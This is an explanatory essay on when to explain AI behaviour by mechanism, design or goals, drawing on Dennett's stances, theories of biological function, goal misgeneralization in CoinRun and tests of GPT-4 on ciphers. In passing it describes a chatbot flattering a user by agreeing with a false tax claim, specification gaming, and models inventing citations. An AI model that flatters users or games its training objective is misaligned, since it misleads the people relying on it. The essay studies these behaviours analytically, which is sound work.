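# When to explain an AI by its function or design rather than by its goals

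## Three ways to explain a system, and what makes one better

A mechanistic explanation of a system's behaviour traces its parts and the causal steps between them. A design-level, or functional, explanation cites what people built the system to do, or what training or natural selection shaped it to do. A goal-based explanation attributes goals and beliefs to the system and assumes that it acts reasonably given them. For example, when a thermostat turns on the boiler, the mechanistic explanation is that a metal strip has cooled and closed a circuit. The design-level explanation is that the thermostat's job is to hold the room at 20 degrees. Someone might also playfully offer a goal-based explanation, that the thermostat wants the room warmer and believes it is cold.

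Choosing the wrong explanation matters more for an AI system than for a thermostat, because two explanations can fit everything the AI system has done so far and still lead to different predictions about what it will do next. Suppose a chatbot has agreed with a customer's false claim about tax law, and the customer is about to check the claim with an accountant. If the chatbot agreed because training favoured agreeable answers, it will probably agree again. But if it agreed because it wants the customer to keep thinking well of it, it has a reason to correct the claim before the accountant does.

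### Dennett's three stances

The best-known version of this division comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. A position mentioned in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) can illustrate all three. The computer could capture its opponent's knight, but doing so would cost it a rook, which is worth more, some moves later.

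From the physical stance, one predicts the move from the actual physical state of the machine and the laws of nature, following the electrical signals through the circuits until a move comes out at the other end. This takes a complete description of the hardware and no assumption about what the hardware is for. Dennett thought it would work in principle and be pointless in practice, since the number of variables would swamp any calculator. Its proper use is breakdown. Flood water in the cabinet changes what the computer will do, and only the physical stance gives a way to predict how. (Researchers who explain a neural network mechanistically seldom go down as far as voltages. They work with the numbers inside the network and the operations on them.)

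Predicting a machine's behavior from the design stance requires its program. The predictor works through the instructions by hand, for example by listing the legal moves, looking a set number of moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions and choosing the move with the best score. The predictor can treat the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or in more detail as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At every level, the prediction assumes that each part does its job, and it fails when a part fails. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, as Dennett pointed out, but the face doesn't show what the clock will do if it is filled with liquid helium.

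To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, one asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has about the game. This doesn't require knowing the computer's wiring or program. If capturing a knight would lose a rook, one predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. Often no single move is best, but the method still rules out most moves. Dennett estimated that in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

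To use this shortcut, the predictor must assume that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good enough to find the rational move. If the program looks only two moves ahead and the rook falls on the fourth, the computer will take the knight. Someone who had read the program could have foreseen this, but someone reasoning about good chess would have got it wrong. The intentional stance is also unreliable for a predictor who plays worse than the machine and cannot work out its best move, a limitation that matters more as machines improve.

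Dennett treated the choice between stances as a practical one. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, describe the traffic between them as a trade: people move from the physical to the design to the intentional stance to save effort, and move back when their predictions go wrong. A system that keeps acting irrationally forces its observers back to the design stance. (Dennett also held that successful belief attributions pick out real patterns in behaviour, which is a stronger claim than that the method is handy.)

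Vermaas and colleagues also found the design stance ambiguous. Dennett sometimes uses it to reconstruct what a designer intended, and sometimes only to assign purposes to a thing and its parts, regardless of who made them or why, as when someone buys an old flat iron to use as a doorstop. The difference hardly showed in a chess program of 1971, because programmers wrote each instruction to serve some purpose. But nobody writes the instructions that a neural network ends up following, so what its parts came to do may differ from what its developers intended. Theories of function differ on which of these determines what a part is for.

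### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides a model's training into three stages.

Pretraining comes first. The network takes in a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then looks up the token that did come next and computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to it:

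loss = −ln p(correct next token)

In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", which the network gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss is about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the network gave the right word a probability of 1. The algorithm averages the loss over many positions, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. To lower the loss, the network has to learn more than grammar. It needs some arithmetic to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and facts about flowers or Virginia Woolf to predict words in other sentences. To generate text, the network's operators draw one token from the probabilities, add it to the text and run the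 network again.

The next stage, instruction tuning, uses the same kind of loss but trains the network on instructions paired with suitable responses, such as a request for a translation followed by the translation.

The last stage uses rewards. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money, and people comparing two replies accept a refusal and reject a suggestion to create fake expense reports. Reinforcement learning or a related method then makes replies like the accepted one more likely. Rewards can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe the simplest form of reinforcement. A learner picks a response at random, a success adds proportional weight to that response, and over many rounds the successful responses replace the others.

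Instruction tuning and reward training together make up most of what developers call post-training, which changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes as a misconception the idea that post-training only adds good manners to an unchanged predictor. A company then builds the finished model into a product, with standing instructions, search tools and perhaps a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. A design-level explanation of a chatbot can therefore draw on several stages of training and product design, which may have pushed its behavior in different directions.

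### Three things people call a goal

"The goal" of such a system may mean what its developers intended, what training rewarded, or what its behaviour steers towards, and these can all differ.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. The teacher intended the student to learn but rewarded right answers, which the student could get by copying. AI developers have the same problem whenever what they can measure is a stand-in for what they want.

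An agent's behaviour can also diverge from the reward, even when the reward is exactly what the developers wanted. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin at the far end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) explains that training rewards the agent for reaching the coin, but its behaviour in training fits two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The coin is always at the end during training, so the two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves it. If a trained agent then runs skilfully to the end of the level and ignores the coin, researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning competent behaviour in a new situation that serves a different goal from the one training was meant to instil.

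The phrase "what its behaviour steers towards" implies nothing about the system's internals. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue it. An agent can count as steering towards the end of the level even if it only has a disposition to keep moving right and no internal representation of where the level ends.

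Technical terms do not always distinguish the three. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the reward used in training the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimize its "behavioral objective". This is harmless in CoinRun, where the reward captures what the designers wanted. In the homework case, it would confuse the lesson that the homework is meant to teach with the mark that the student receives.

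The remark "GPT is just a text predictor", about OpenAI's language models, shows what goes wrong when people shift from one sense to another. The remark correctly describes both the pretraining objective and the form of the computation, since each call to the model returns probabilities for the next token, even inside a product that browses the web or runs code. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a source of the view, called next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models. Shanahan thought it noteworthy that such a simple operation is enough for reasoning problems the model has never seen, and he did not mean the phrase as a limit on the models' abilities.

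The word "just" is a problem because people can take it to imply more, for example that nothing else shaped the system. That is false of any chatbot that has been through post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play.

Another is that the system's behaviour steers towards accurate prediction, for example by nudging a conversation onto predictable ground. Pretraining offers little support for this. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the algorithm ignores each guess the network makes and supplies the true next word. The network's output therefore never affects the text it must predict next, so it could not lower the loss by making that text easier to predict. The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from Astral Codex Ten, argues the general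 point from human evolution. Natural selection shaped brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The analogy shows that one cannot infer a system's aims or inner workings directly from the process that produced it, though it leaves open what they are. People make the same unsupported inference when they conclude that a model trained with rewards must want reward.

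"Just" can also imply that no further explanation is worth having. Grzankowski and colleagues argue against this by imagining two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Next-token prediction cannot explain this difference, because both models do it. The example counts more against a thin design-level explanation than against design-level explanation in general, since one that includes what each model was trained on can explain the difference.

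### What makes one explanation better

One explanation can be better than another because it predicts more accurately in new situations, needs only information that someone can get, or shows what to change.

Accuracy has to be judged in new situations because almost any explanation can be made to fit old ones. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern he was speaking from. One could describe it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but it adds nothing, since everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to match. A fair comparison requires a prediction from each explanation before the result is known, and each prediction must be specific enough to turn out wrong. In CoinRun, "the agent will go for the coin" and "the agent will go for the end of the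 level" predict the same behaviour when the coin is at the end of the level, so testing them requires moving the coin.

If only accuracy mattered, the physical stance would always be best, at least in principle, so the comparison must also consider what information a person has. A developer knows the training objective, has the training data and can inspect the weights. A customer may have only a published description and the system's replies, so a goal inferred from a few conversations could be their best guide. But if it takes thousands of test runs to find out which goal fits, a plain statement of what training rewarded may lead to the same prediction sooner.

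Dennett matched each stance to a role. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner takes the design stance, and the person who repairs it takes the physical stance. An opponent who assumes that the computer is trying to win may predict its moves very well, but a programmer who wants to change how it plays, for example to stop it losing rooks, needs to know how many moves ahead it searches.

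Changing a trained system often means changing its training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. One is to maximize the average reward across many environments. The other is to minimize the worst-case regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. The paper proves that when training only approximately reaches its objective, goal misgeneralization can occur under the average-reward objective but not under the regret objective. In grid-world experiments, a standard method based on average reward produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. Saying that an agent "wants" the wrong thing may predict its next move well, but explaining its behavior by the training objective gave the researchers something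 to replace.

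## What it means for a trained system to have a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists call only the pumping its function. A theory of function has to separate functions from side effects in this way. Most philosophers think it should also allow for malfunction, where an item has a function that it cannot perform. Biologists still call pumping the function of a heart that has stopped, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, whose function is still to secrete melatonin even if it can no longer do so.

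Philosophers developed their theories of function mainly for organs and tools, and these theories disagree about neural networks. If a chat model makes up a reference to a journal article, some theories imply that a part of the model has malfunctioned, while others imply that every part did what it is there to do. The difference matters for prediction because a fault that training failed to remove should appear in different situations from a behavior that training rewarded.

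### Functions that explain why a thing exists

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. On his account, X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives an example from medicine: researchers who suggest that the appendix's function is to shelter useful bacteria during gut infections are offering a causal explanation of why the appendix exists. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the later literature had been refining Wright's idea.

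Wright's account gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks last longer on a beach than soft ones, so the rocks that remain are there because they withstand erosion. But nobody thinks that withstanding erosion is their function, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles. The account also misses some functions. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) imagined a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people had told the time by its shadow for centuries. Cummins thought that this use could give the fragment a function, although casting a shadow had nothing to do with how it got there.

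Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander excluded the rocks by specifying what kind of history gives an item a function. An item's selected-effect function is what its predecessors did that led selection to favour items of its type. In Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a body part's function is to do what parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Rocks on a beach have no ancestors, so they have no functions.

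This also shows how zebras can have stripes because stripes deter flies, even though an effect cannot bring about its own cause. As the philosopher Justin Garson explains, the stripes of past zebras deterred biting flies, which helped striped zebras leave more offspring than stripeless ones, and that is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. The stripes have this function because of that history, even if their present condition keeps them from performing it. A trait can therefore have a function that it seldom or never performs. Millikan's example is sperm, which exist to fertilize eggs although most never do.

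Traits can lose functions too. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that natural selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying. Some defenders of the theory therefore base a trait's function only on recent selection, including the kind that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations.

The hardest case is one in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person. The replica's heart pumps as well as anyone's, but on the selected-effects theory it has no function, because nothing selected it. Defenders such as Capraru accept this conclusion and think it is less strange than it sounds, but it means that two physically identical things, which would behave identically in any test, can differ in what their parts are for.

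### Functions as contributions to a larger system

Cummins thought that scientists use functions to explain what a system does, such as how blood circulates, rather than why its parts are there. He argued that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to their presence. It also doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts rather than some other device that does the same job, as an artificial pump can. A defender of selected effects would answer that the pumping of earlier hearts is causally relevant to the existence of later ones, but Cummins's account of what functions do explain survives this reply.

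On that proposal, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. This causal-role function depends on which capacity one wants to explain, and one can identify it without knowing the system's history. An engineer can open an unfamiliar machine, work out how its parts together produce what the machine does, and assign each part a function without knowing who made the machine or why.

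Malfunction is hard to explain if a part's function is something it actually contributes, because a part that cannot do the job then does not have the function. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin would not be malfunctioning, because secreting melatonin would no longer be its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Some supporters of causal roles argue that biology can do without a notion of malfunction. Others say that abnormal functioning is whatever is statistically unusual for parts of that type. The second reply would oddly imply that a flaw shared by nearly every AI model is not a malfunction.

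Many philosophers think both theories describe something real. Garson, following Neander, distinguishes a "proper" sense of function, which allows for malfunction, from a "minimal" sense, which covers whatever a structure enables. A crushed kneecap has malfunctioned in the proper sense, but in the minimal sense it has only changed what it enables. Switching between the two senses causes much confusion, and AI researchers can make the same switch when they say that part of a network "is for" detecting names or dates.

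### Parts that training keeps but does not copy

Millikan's and Neander's theory applies mainly to things that reproduce, which leaves out many things that seem to have functions. Neurons do not have offspring, but some neurons and connections in a brain outlast others because of what they do, and this looks like selection. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, therefore dropped the requirement of copying. On the extended theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it multiply more, or last longer, than others in the same population. A baby who learns that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a quiet one has acquired a disposition with a new function, though nothing has copied the cry. Garson's main argument is that the original theory is justified because it explains why things are there and how they can malfunction, so if retention explains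 both equally well, requiring copying is arbitrary.

Now that retention is enough for a function, rocks are a counterexample again, because hard rocks stay on the beach while soft ones wear away. Garson first answered that selection happens within a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then offered cases in which rocks do affect one another, first in a pile where waves grind them together, then in a rockfall and finally in a rock tumbler. Garson's latest definition requires that the members of a population be of the same type and affect each other's prospects through their use of common resources. Animals drinking from one pool meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler do not, because they are not using up a common resource.

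A network's weights are more like the neurons than the zebras. Ordinary training changes the weights of a single network a little at a time, rather than breeding new weights from the best of the old ones. Patterns of weights that help lower the loss tend to survive the next round of changes, and patterns that raise it tend not to. Companies copy a finished model onto many machines, but by then training has already settled what its parts do. If retention is enough for a function, training can produce functions the way learning does in a brain, but if functions require copying, no part of the network gets one directly from training.

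It is harder to say whether a network satisfies Garson's condition about resources. A model's possible responses do compete for something limited, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Training that makes "all" more likely after "So long and thanks for" takes probability away from other words. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that simple reinforcement has the same mathematical form as natural selection, with the weight on each response as the share of a population that gives it and the reward as fitness. The parts inside a network fit the condition less well. They share an error signal, so once one part has corrected an error, training does little more to make the others correct it, and this is at least something like drawing on a common pool. But the usual training method calculates which small change would lower the loss rather than trying out rival parts and keeping the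 best, so a critic could object that it builds parts without selecting among them.

One reply to this objection keeps the demand for copying. Millikan distinguished direct functions, which come from an item's own ancestry, from derived ones, which an item gets from the device that produced it. Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers, thinks derived functions are all a brain needs. A synapse has no ancestors, but it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce such synapses. Similarly, developers copy and reuse training algorithms that work, so the algorithm may have a direct function and the weights a derived one. Derived functions also allow for a further kind of malfunction. *In Defense of Proper Functions* notes that the producing device sometimes works under abnormal conditions and turns out items that cannot do their job. Bad training data could have this effect on a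 network.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues against the extension from Millikan's view, on which a function is an effect that a thing's ancestors produced, so a thing without ancestors cannot have one. Conley likewise thinks cases like the rocks arise when philosophers drop the requirement of copying. Garson answers that requiring copying does not exclude such cases either, because clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. For a language model, the dispute mostly affects how its parts get their functions from training, but they can have functions on either view.

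### What training can select for

Pretraining rewards correct predictions about text, so even if the parts of a language model have functions, perhaps none of them has the function of tracking anything outside text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can also produce "world-involving" functions, meaning that success depends on how things are in the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it accomplishes by predicting tokens. The ultimate functions can be world-involving.

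Their clearest case comes from post-training. Suppose the judges who compare answers prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training on their choices favours internal states that help produce true answers, including states that carry information about the world. On the selected-effects theory, carrying this information becomes the function of those states. The judges' preferences drive the selection, but this need not make the function a matter of opinion. Garson makes the same point about traits that arise from mate choice, where minds can take part in the selection but the function depends on the selection having happened.

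A more controversial argument is that pretraining alone can give a network the function of tracking states of the world. The same state can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the state than by memorizing sentences. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded whether each square was empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent. When they altered that encoding to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such functions only in limited domains, because a game has explicit rules and a fixed stock of pieces, positions and legal moves, while ordinary text follows few rigid rules.

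The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that pretrained models are already so impressive that post-training is too marginal a procedure to be what makes a model's states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since simple animals have internal states that are about the world and a very capable system might have none. This seems right, but it also means that one cannot infer a model's functions from its abilities.

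They accept an even stronger consequence. In a case they call Swamp LLM, a random number generator happens to give an untrained network exactly the weights of a trained one. The two networks would produce the same outputs, but only the trained one would have functions and internal states that could be right or wrong about something. Briefly training the other network would start to give it both.

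### When a system takes on a new function

Training can also change what a whole system is for. Grzankowski and colleagues contrast Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, and its makers altered it for its new use as a toy, for example by adding colours. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still a water displacer, however well it lubricates.

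They apply this reasoning to language models. Hardly anyone says that a language model is just a number cruncher, even though it does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, because pretraining has adjusted that arithmetic to predict words. And if optimization for predicting words is enough to make a network a word predictor, further optimization for answering questions or giving advice is enough to make it more than a word predictor.

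The argument applies only to models that have had post-training. A company could take a model that has only been pretrained, give it standing instructions and sell it as a legal adviser. By Grzankowski and colleagues' standard, giving legal advice would be a use of that model but not its function, as with WD-40 on the hinge. The argument also doesn't show that a chat model has stopped being a predictor. Common post-training methods keep the model's behaviour fairly close to what it was, so much of what it learned in pretraining remains. A chat model may well have kept its old function along with its new one, unlike Play-Doh, which is no longer a wallpaper cleaner.

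Cummins wrote that "standard use may confer a function on something," so a stone that someone regularly uses to sharpen knives has the function of sharpening them. If that is right, a model's function can change when its standard use changes, without any more training.

### Functions that come from use

People's intentions settle the functions of most tools, but they may not settle the functions of a neural network's parts. Cummins noted that a part gets into a designed artifact because the designer believes it will do a certain job. Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of a network, which emerge in training. In a 2024 article, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, the philosopher Hurshman concluded that these parts have no functions derived from intentions.

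*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, offers a way to attribute functions to AI systems and their components without relying on etiological functions. (Etiological functions are selected-effect functions, and metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning.) On the paper's definition, an AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component of a system has a deployment function if something it does contributes to what the system is for, whether or not anyone knows that it does.

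The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates is the minerals' function because it helps the concrete do what the Romans wanted. In the same way, a company that deploys a chatbot to answer questions can give functions to parts that no one in the company has identified.

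This resembles Cummins's theory, but what people want from the system determines which capacity is chosen. It allows for malfunction, because the system is supposed to do something, and a part malfunctions when it stops making its usual contribution. It is less clear that this works in every case. If a firm deploys a chatbot for a task the chatbot has never been able to do, the system fails at its function, but no part has ever contributed to success, so no part has a function to fail at.

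The paper's main objection to the selected-effects account of function is that training history is irrelevant to the aims of interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks. They typically want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. When they say that an internal state represents a fact, they are explaining how it helps with the tasks people now use the model for, though training may have stabilized that state for a different reason.

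Defenders of history can reasonably reply that it helps predict failures, one of the aims that were supposed to make it irrelevant. Suppose developers trained a model on ratings from people who liked confident medical answers, and a hospital now uses it to decide which patients to see first. The deployment function determines what counts as a failure. But to predict where failures will occur, the hospital would do better to know what the raters rewarded, since the model is likely to go wrong where the confident answer and the correct one differ. The gap between what training stabilized and what people now want is therefore a reason to study the history.

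Swamp LLM shows the limit of this reply. The trained network and the copy that arose by chance have the same weights, so anyone who fully understood those weights could predict both equally well without knowing their history. Nobody understands a large model that thoroughly, so for now a record of what training rewarded is useful evidence about what the weights do, and it is often easier to get than other evidence. This is a reason to use history for prediction, but it does not show that history is what makes something a function.

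A second reply is that a function that depends on people's intentions cannot explain how a mental state can be about anything, because intentions are themselves about things. Garson makes this point about theories of representation in general. It is weaker against a theory restricted to artifacts, which can take human minds for granted. But Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning apart from anyone's interpretation, and deployment functions cannot give the states that kind of meaning.

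### An invented citation

A student asks a chat model for an article showing that afternoon naps improve spelling. The model gives two authors, a year, a title and the name of a real journal, but no such article exists. Suppose the developers pretrained the model on text full of references, then tuned it with ratings from people who liked well-sourced answers but only sometimes checked the sources.

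To apply Wright's account, we first find out why the model tends to produce references at all. It does so because references of the right form were often good predictions in pretraining, and because raters later liked them. An invented reference also has the right form, so if this is the whole explanation, the model has not malfunctioned when it invents one. We should expect more invented references when a question calls for a source and the model does not have a real one, and we should expect them to look right, with plausible names and a suitable journal.

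On Millikan's and Neander's theory, the weights get their functions only through the training algorithm. If the relevant function is the one from pretraining, producing a likely continuation, then a model that invents a reference has performed it. If tuning was meant to produce parts that track which articles exist, the invented reference may instead be a malfunction. Raters who approve fake references put the algorithm in abnormal conditions, and it may then produce a part that has never been able to do its job. Whether that job is to satisfy the raters or to serve the developers' purpose in hiring them is disputed. On this reading, invented references should be most common on subjects where the raters checked least, and checking more references in a new round of tuning should reduce them.

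With Garson's extension, the weights can have functions of their own, and the same part can have more than one. It might have acquired the function of producing likely references in pretraining and that of producing real ones in tuning. The invented article would then fulfil the pretraining function but not the tuning one. Garson accepts that functions from different selection processes can conflict, and gives the brain's reward system as a possible case, since evolution shaped it to pursue food and sex, and learning can turn it towards cocaine. For famous papers, the same output fulfils both functions, because the likeliest reference is also a real one. The model should therefore do well on famous papers and badly on obscure topics, where a likely reference may not exist.

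Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have internal states with the function of tracking the world, since having a function does not require performing it reliably. To the extent that the raters rewarded accuracy, a model that makes such an error has misrepresented something. If they never rewarded it, the model may have had no function to fail at. Whether the model has failed also depends on its tuning under Grzankowski and colleagues' standard. A model optimized to answer questions has given a bad answer, while a purely pretrained model has only continued the text.

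Under Cummins's theory, the event is not a malfunction, however it is described. Some part of the model contributes to its capacity to write scholarly prose, and that part made its contribution here. In an explanation of the model's capacity to give real references, the same part may have no role. What the model will do next depends on how its parts work now. Perhaps one part composes references and another blocks them when the topic is unfamiliar. If so, the model will invent an article whenever the second part misclassifies an unfamiliar topic as familiar. Such a prediction could be very precise and would also hold for Swamp LLM, but making it requires looking inside the network.

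On the deployment theory, whether a model has failed when it invents an article depends on who is using it. If a university library deployed the model to find literature, the system has failed, and any part that normally helps it keep to real articles has malfunctioned. If a novelist is using the same model to fill a fictional professor's bookshelf, the invented article is what the novelist wanted. Both users should expect the same rate of invention from the same weights, since their purposes don't change how the network computes. But the library has a reason to connect the model to a catalogue, so they should expect different things to happen after that.

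## The case for explaining an AI by what it was trained to do

We can predict some of a language model's mistakes from its training without settling which theory of function is right. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out which tasks should be hard for a system that had learned to predict Internet text, and gave those tasks to two of OpenAI's models. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) The models made mistakes that a person would not. For example, GPT-4 could usually decode a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, but almost never one that moves each letter two places.

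### The teleological approach

People can give a language model almost any task, but researchers can run only so many tests, so they need a way to choose. Many choose tests written for people, such as school exams. McCoy and colleagues objected that these tests mostly show what models have in common with people and can miss weaknesses that people don't share.

Explaining an AI by what it was trained to do is an approach borrowed from biology and cognitive science, where researchers often study a mind by asking what problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. Their relatives, scrub jays, depend much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew this but nothing about the birds' brains would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and the nutcrackers did perform better when Balda and Kamil tested both birds in 1989.

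McCoy and colleagues call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. The goal here is the training objective, so the approach doesn't require the model to want anything.

The method starts by describing the problem the system had to solve in training. The description covers the training task, data and architecture. For the models of 2023, the task was to predict the next word, the data were Internet text (including computer code), and the architecture was a transformer, a type of neural network.

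The next step is to work out what these conditions favour. Neural networks generally do better on a task the more examples of it they have trained on, so a language model should do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. The argument for this uses Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

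P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, and the second should make no difference. But a network estimates the first factor imperfectly and gives some wrong answers a value above zero. The second factor then raises the probability of whichever of them looks most like ordinary text. Suppose a network rates a coded message as nine times as probable if its last word is "owl" than if it is "own", but "own" is 100 times as common in that position. Multiplying the two factors makes "own" about 11 times as probable as "owl".

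McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as computational-level analysis, the vision scientist David Marr's term for studying what problem a system solves rather than how.

They also predicted that unlikely inputs would cause trouble, but less than unlikely outputs. An unusual input matters only when the model needs experience with that particular text, whereas the bias towards likely outputs can appear whenever the model is at all uncertain.

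### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The last step is to test the predictions. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, including ciphers, sorting, counting and multiplication. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. To vary how likely the answers were, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words with improbable ones to make a less likely set, and shuffled the words of those sentences to make a very unlikely set. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of about the same difficulty, such as common and rare versions of Pig Latin. In Pig Latin, a speaker moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay", but the versions differ by a letter in what they add to words that begin with a vowel.

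GPT-4's accuracy fell in each of these comparisons:

| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely word sequence) |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely word sequence) |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% (likely sentence) | 28% (unlikely word sequence) |
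| Turn English into Pig Latin | 42% (most common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (from first letters) | 3% (from second letters) |
| Sort a list of words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Multiply and add | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (similar formula with no special use) |

How common a task is in Internet text explains these results better than how difficult it is. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common there, and 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it. Number sorting served as a control. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times more common than reverse alphabetical order in a large public collection of web text. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in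 both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy.

The approach also predicted particular wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their likely sentences to an unlikely word with similar spelling, encoded the result and asked the models to decode it. Both models produced the original, likelier sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in a sentence about people building a bridge of their "owl". With a rare shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, in one case the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

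Some details did not fit this explanation. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggested that OpenAI's training data might contain a different mix of documents, which outsiders cannot check. GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as "decryption", a less common word, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected errors, so their results show that the effect exists but not how often ordinary users run into it.

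### Why the goal of solving the cipher does not predict the gaps

Suppose we predict GPT-4's answers by assuming that it wants to decode the message and knows how shift ciphers work. The researchers always told it the size of the shift and showed it an example. Its goal and the best way to reach it, moving every letter back, are the same whether the hidden message is a news sentence or a jumble. We should therefore expect about the same accuracy with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3.

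The goal of decoding a message could explain why GPT-4 favours likely sentences, but only if GPT-4 is unsure of some letters. A human codebreaker in that position would also guess that the message made sense, so preferring "own" to "owl" can be a reasonable way to pursue the goal. But GPT-4 could simply work the letters out, and it would also have to be far less sure of them when the shift is 2 than when it is 3. Wanting to decode a message implies neither kind of uncertainty. Someone who favours goal-based explanation might add that GPT-4 has had more practice with a shift of 3, but the prediction would then come from the training data, which makes it an explanation from what Dennett called the design stance.

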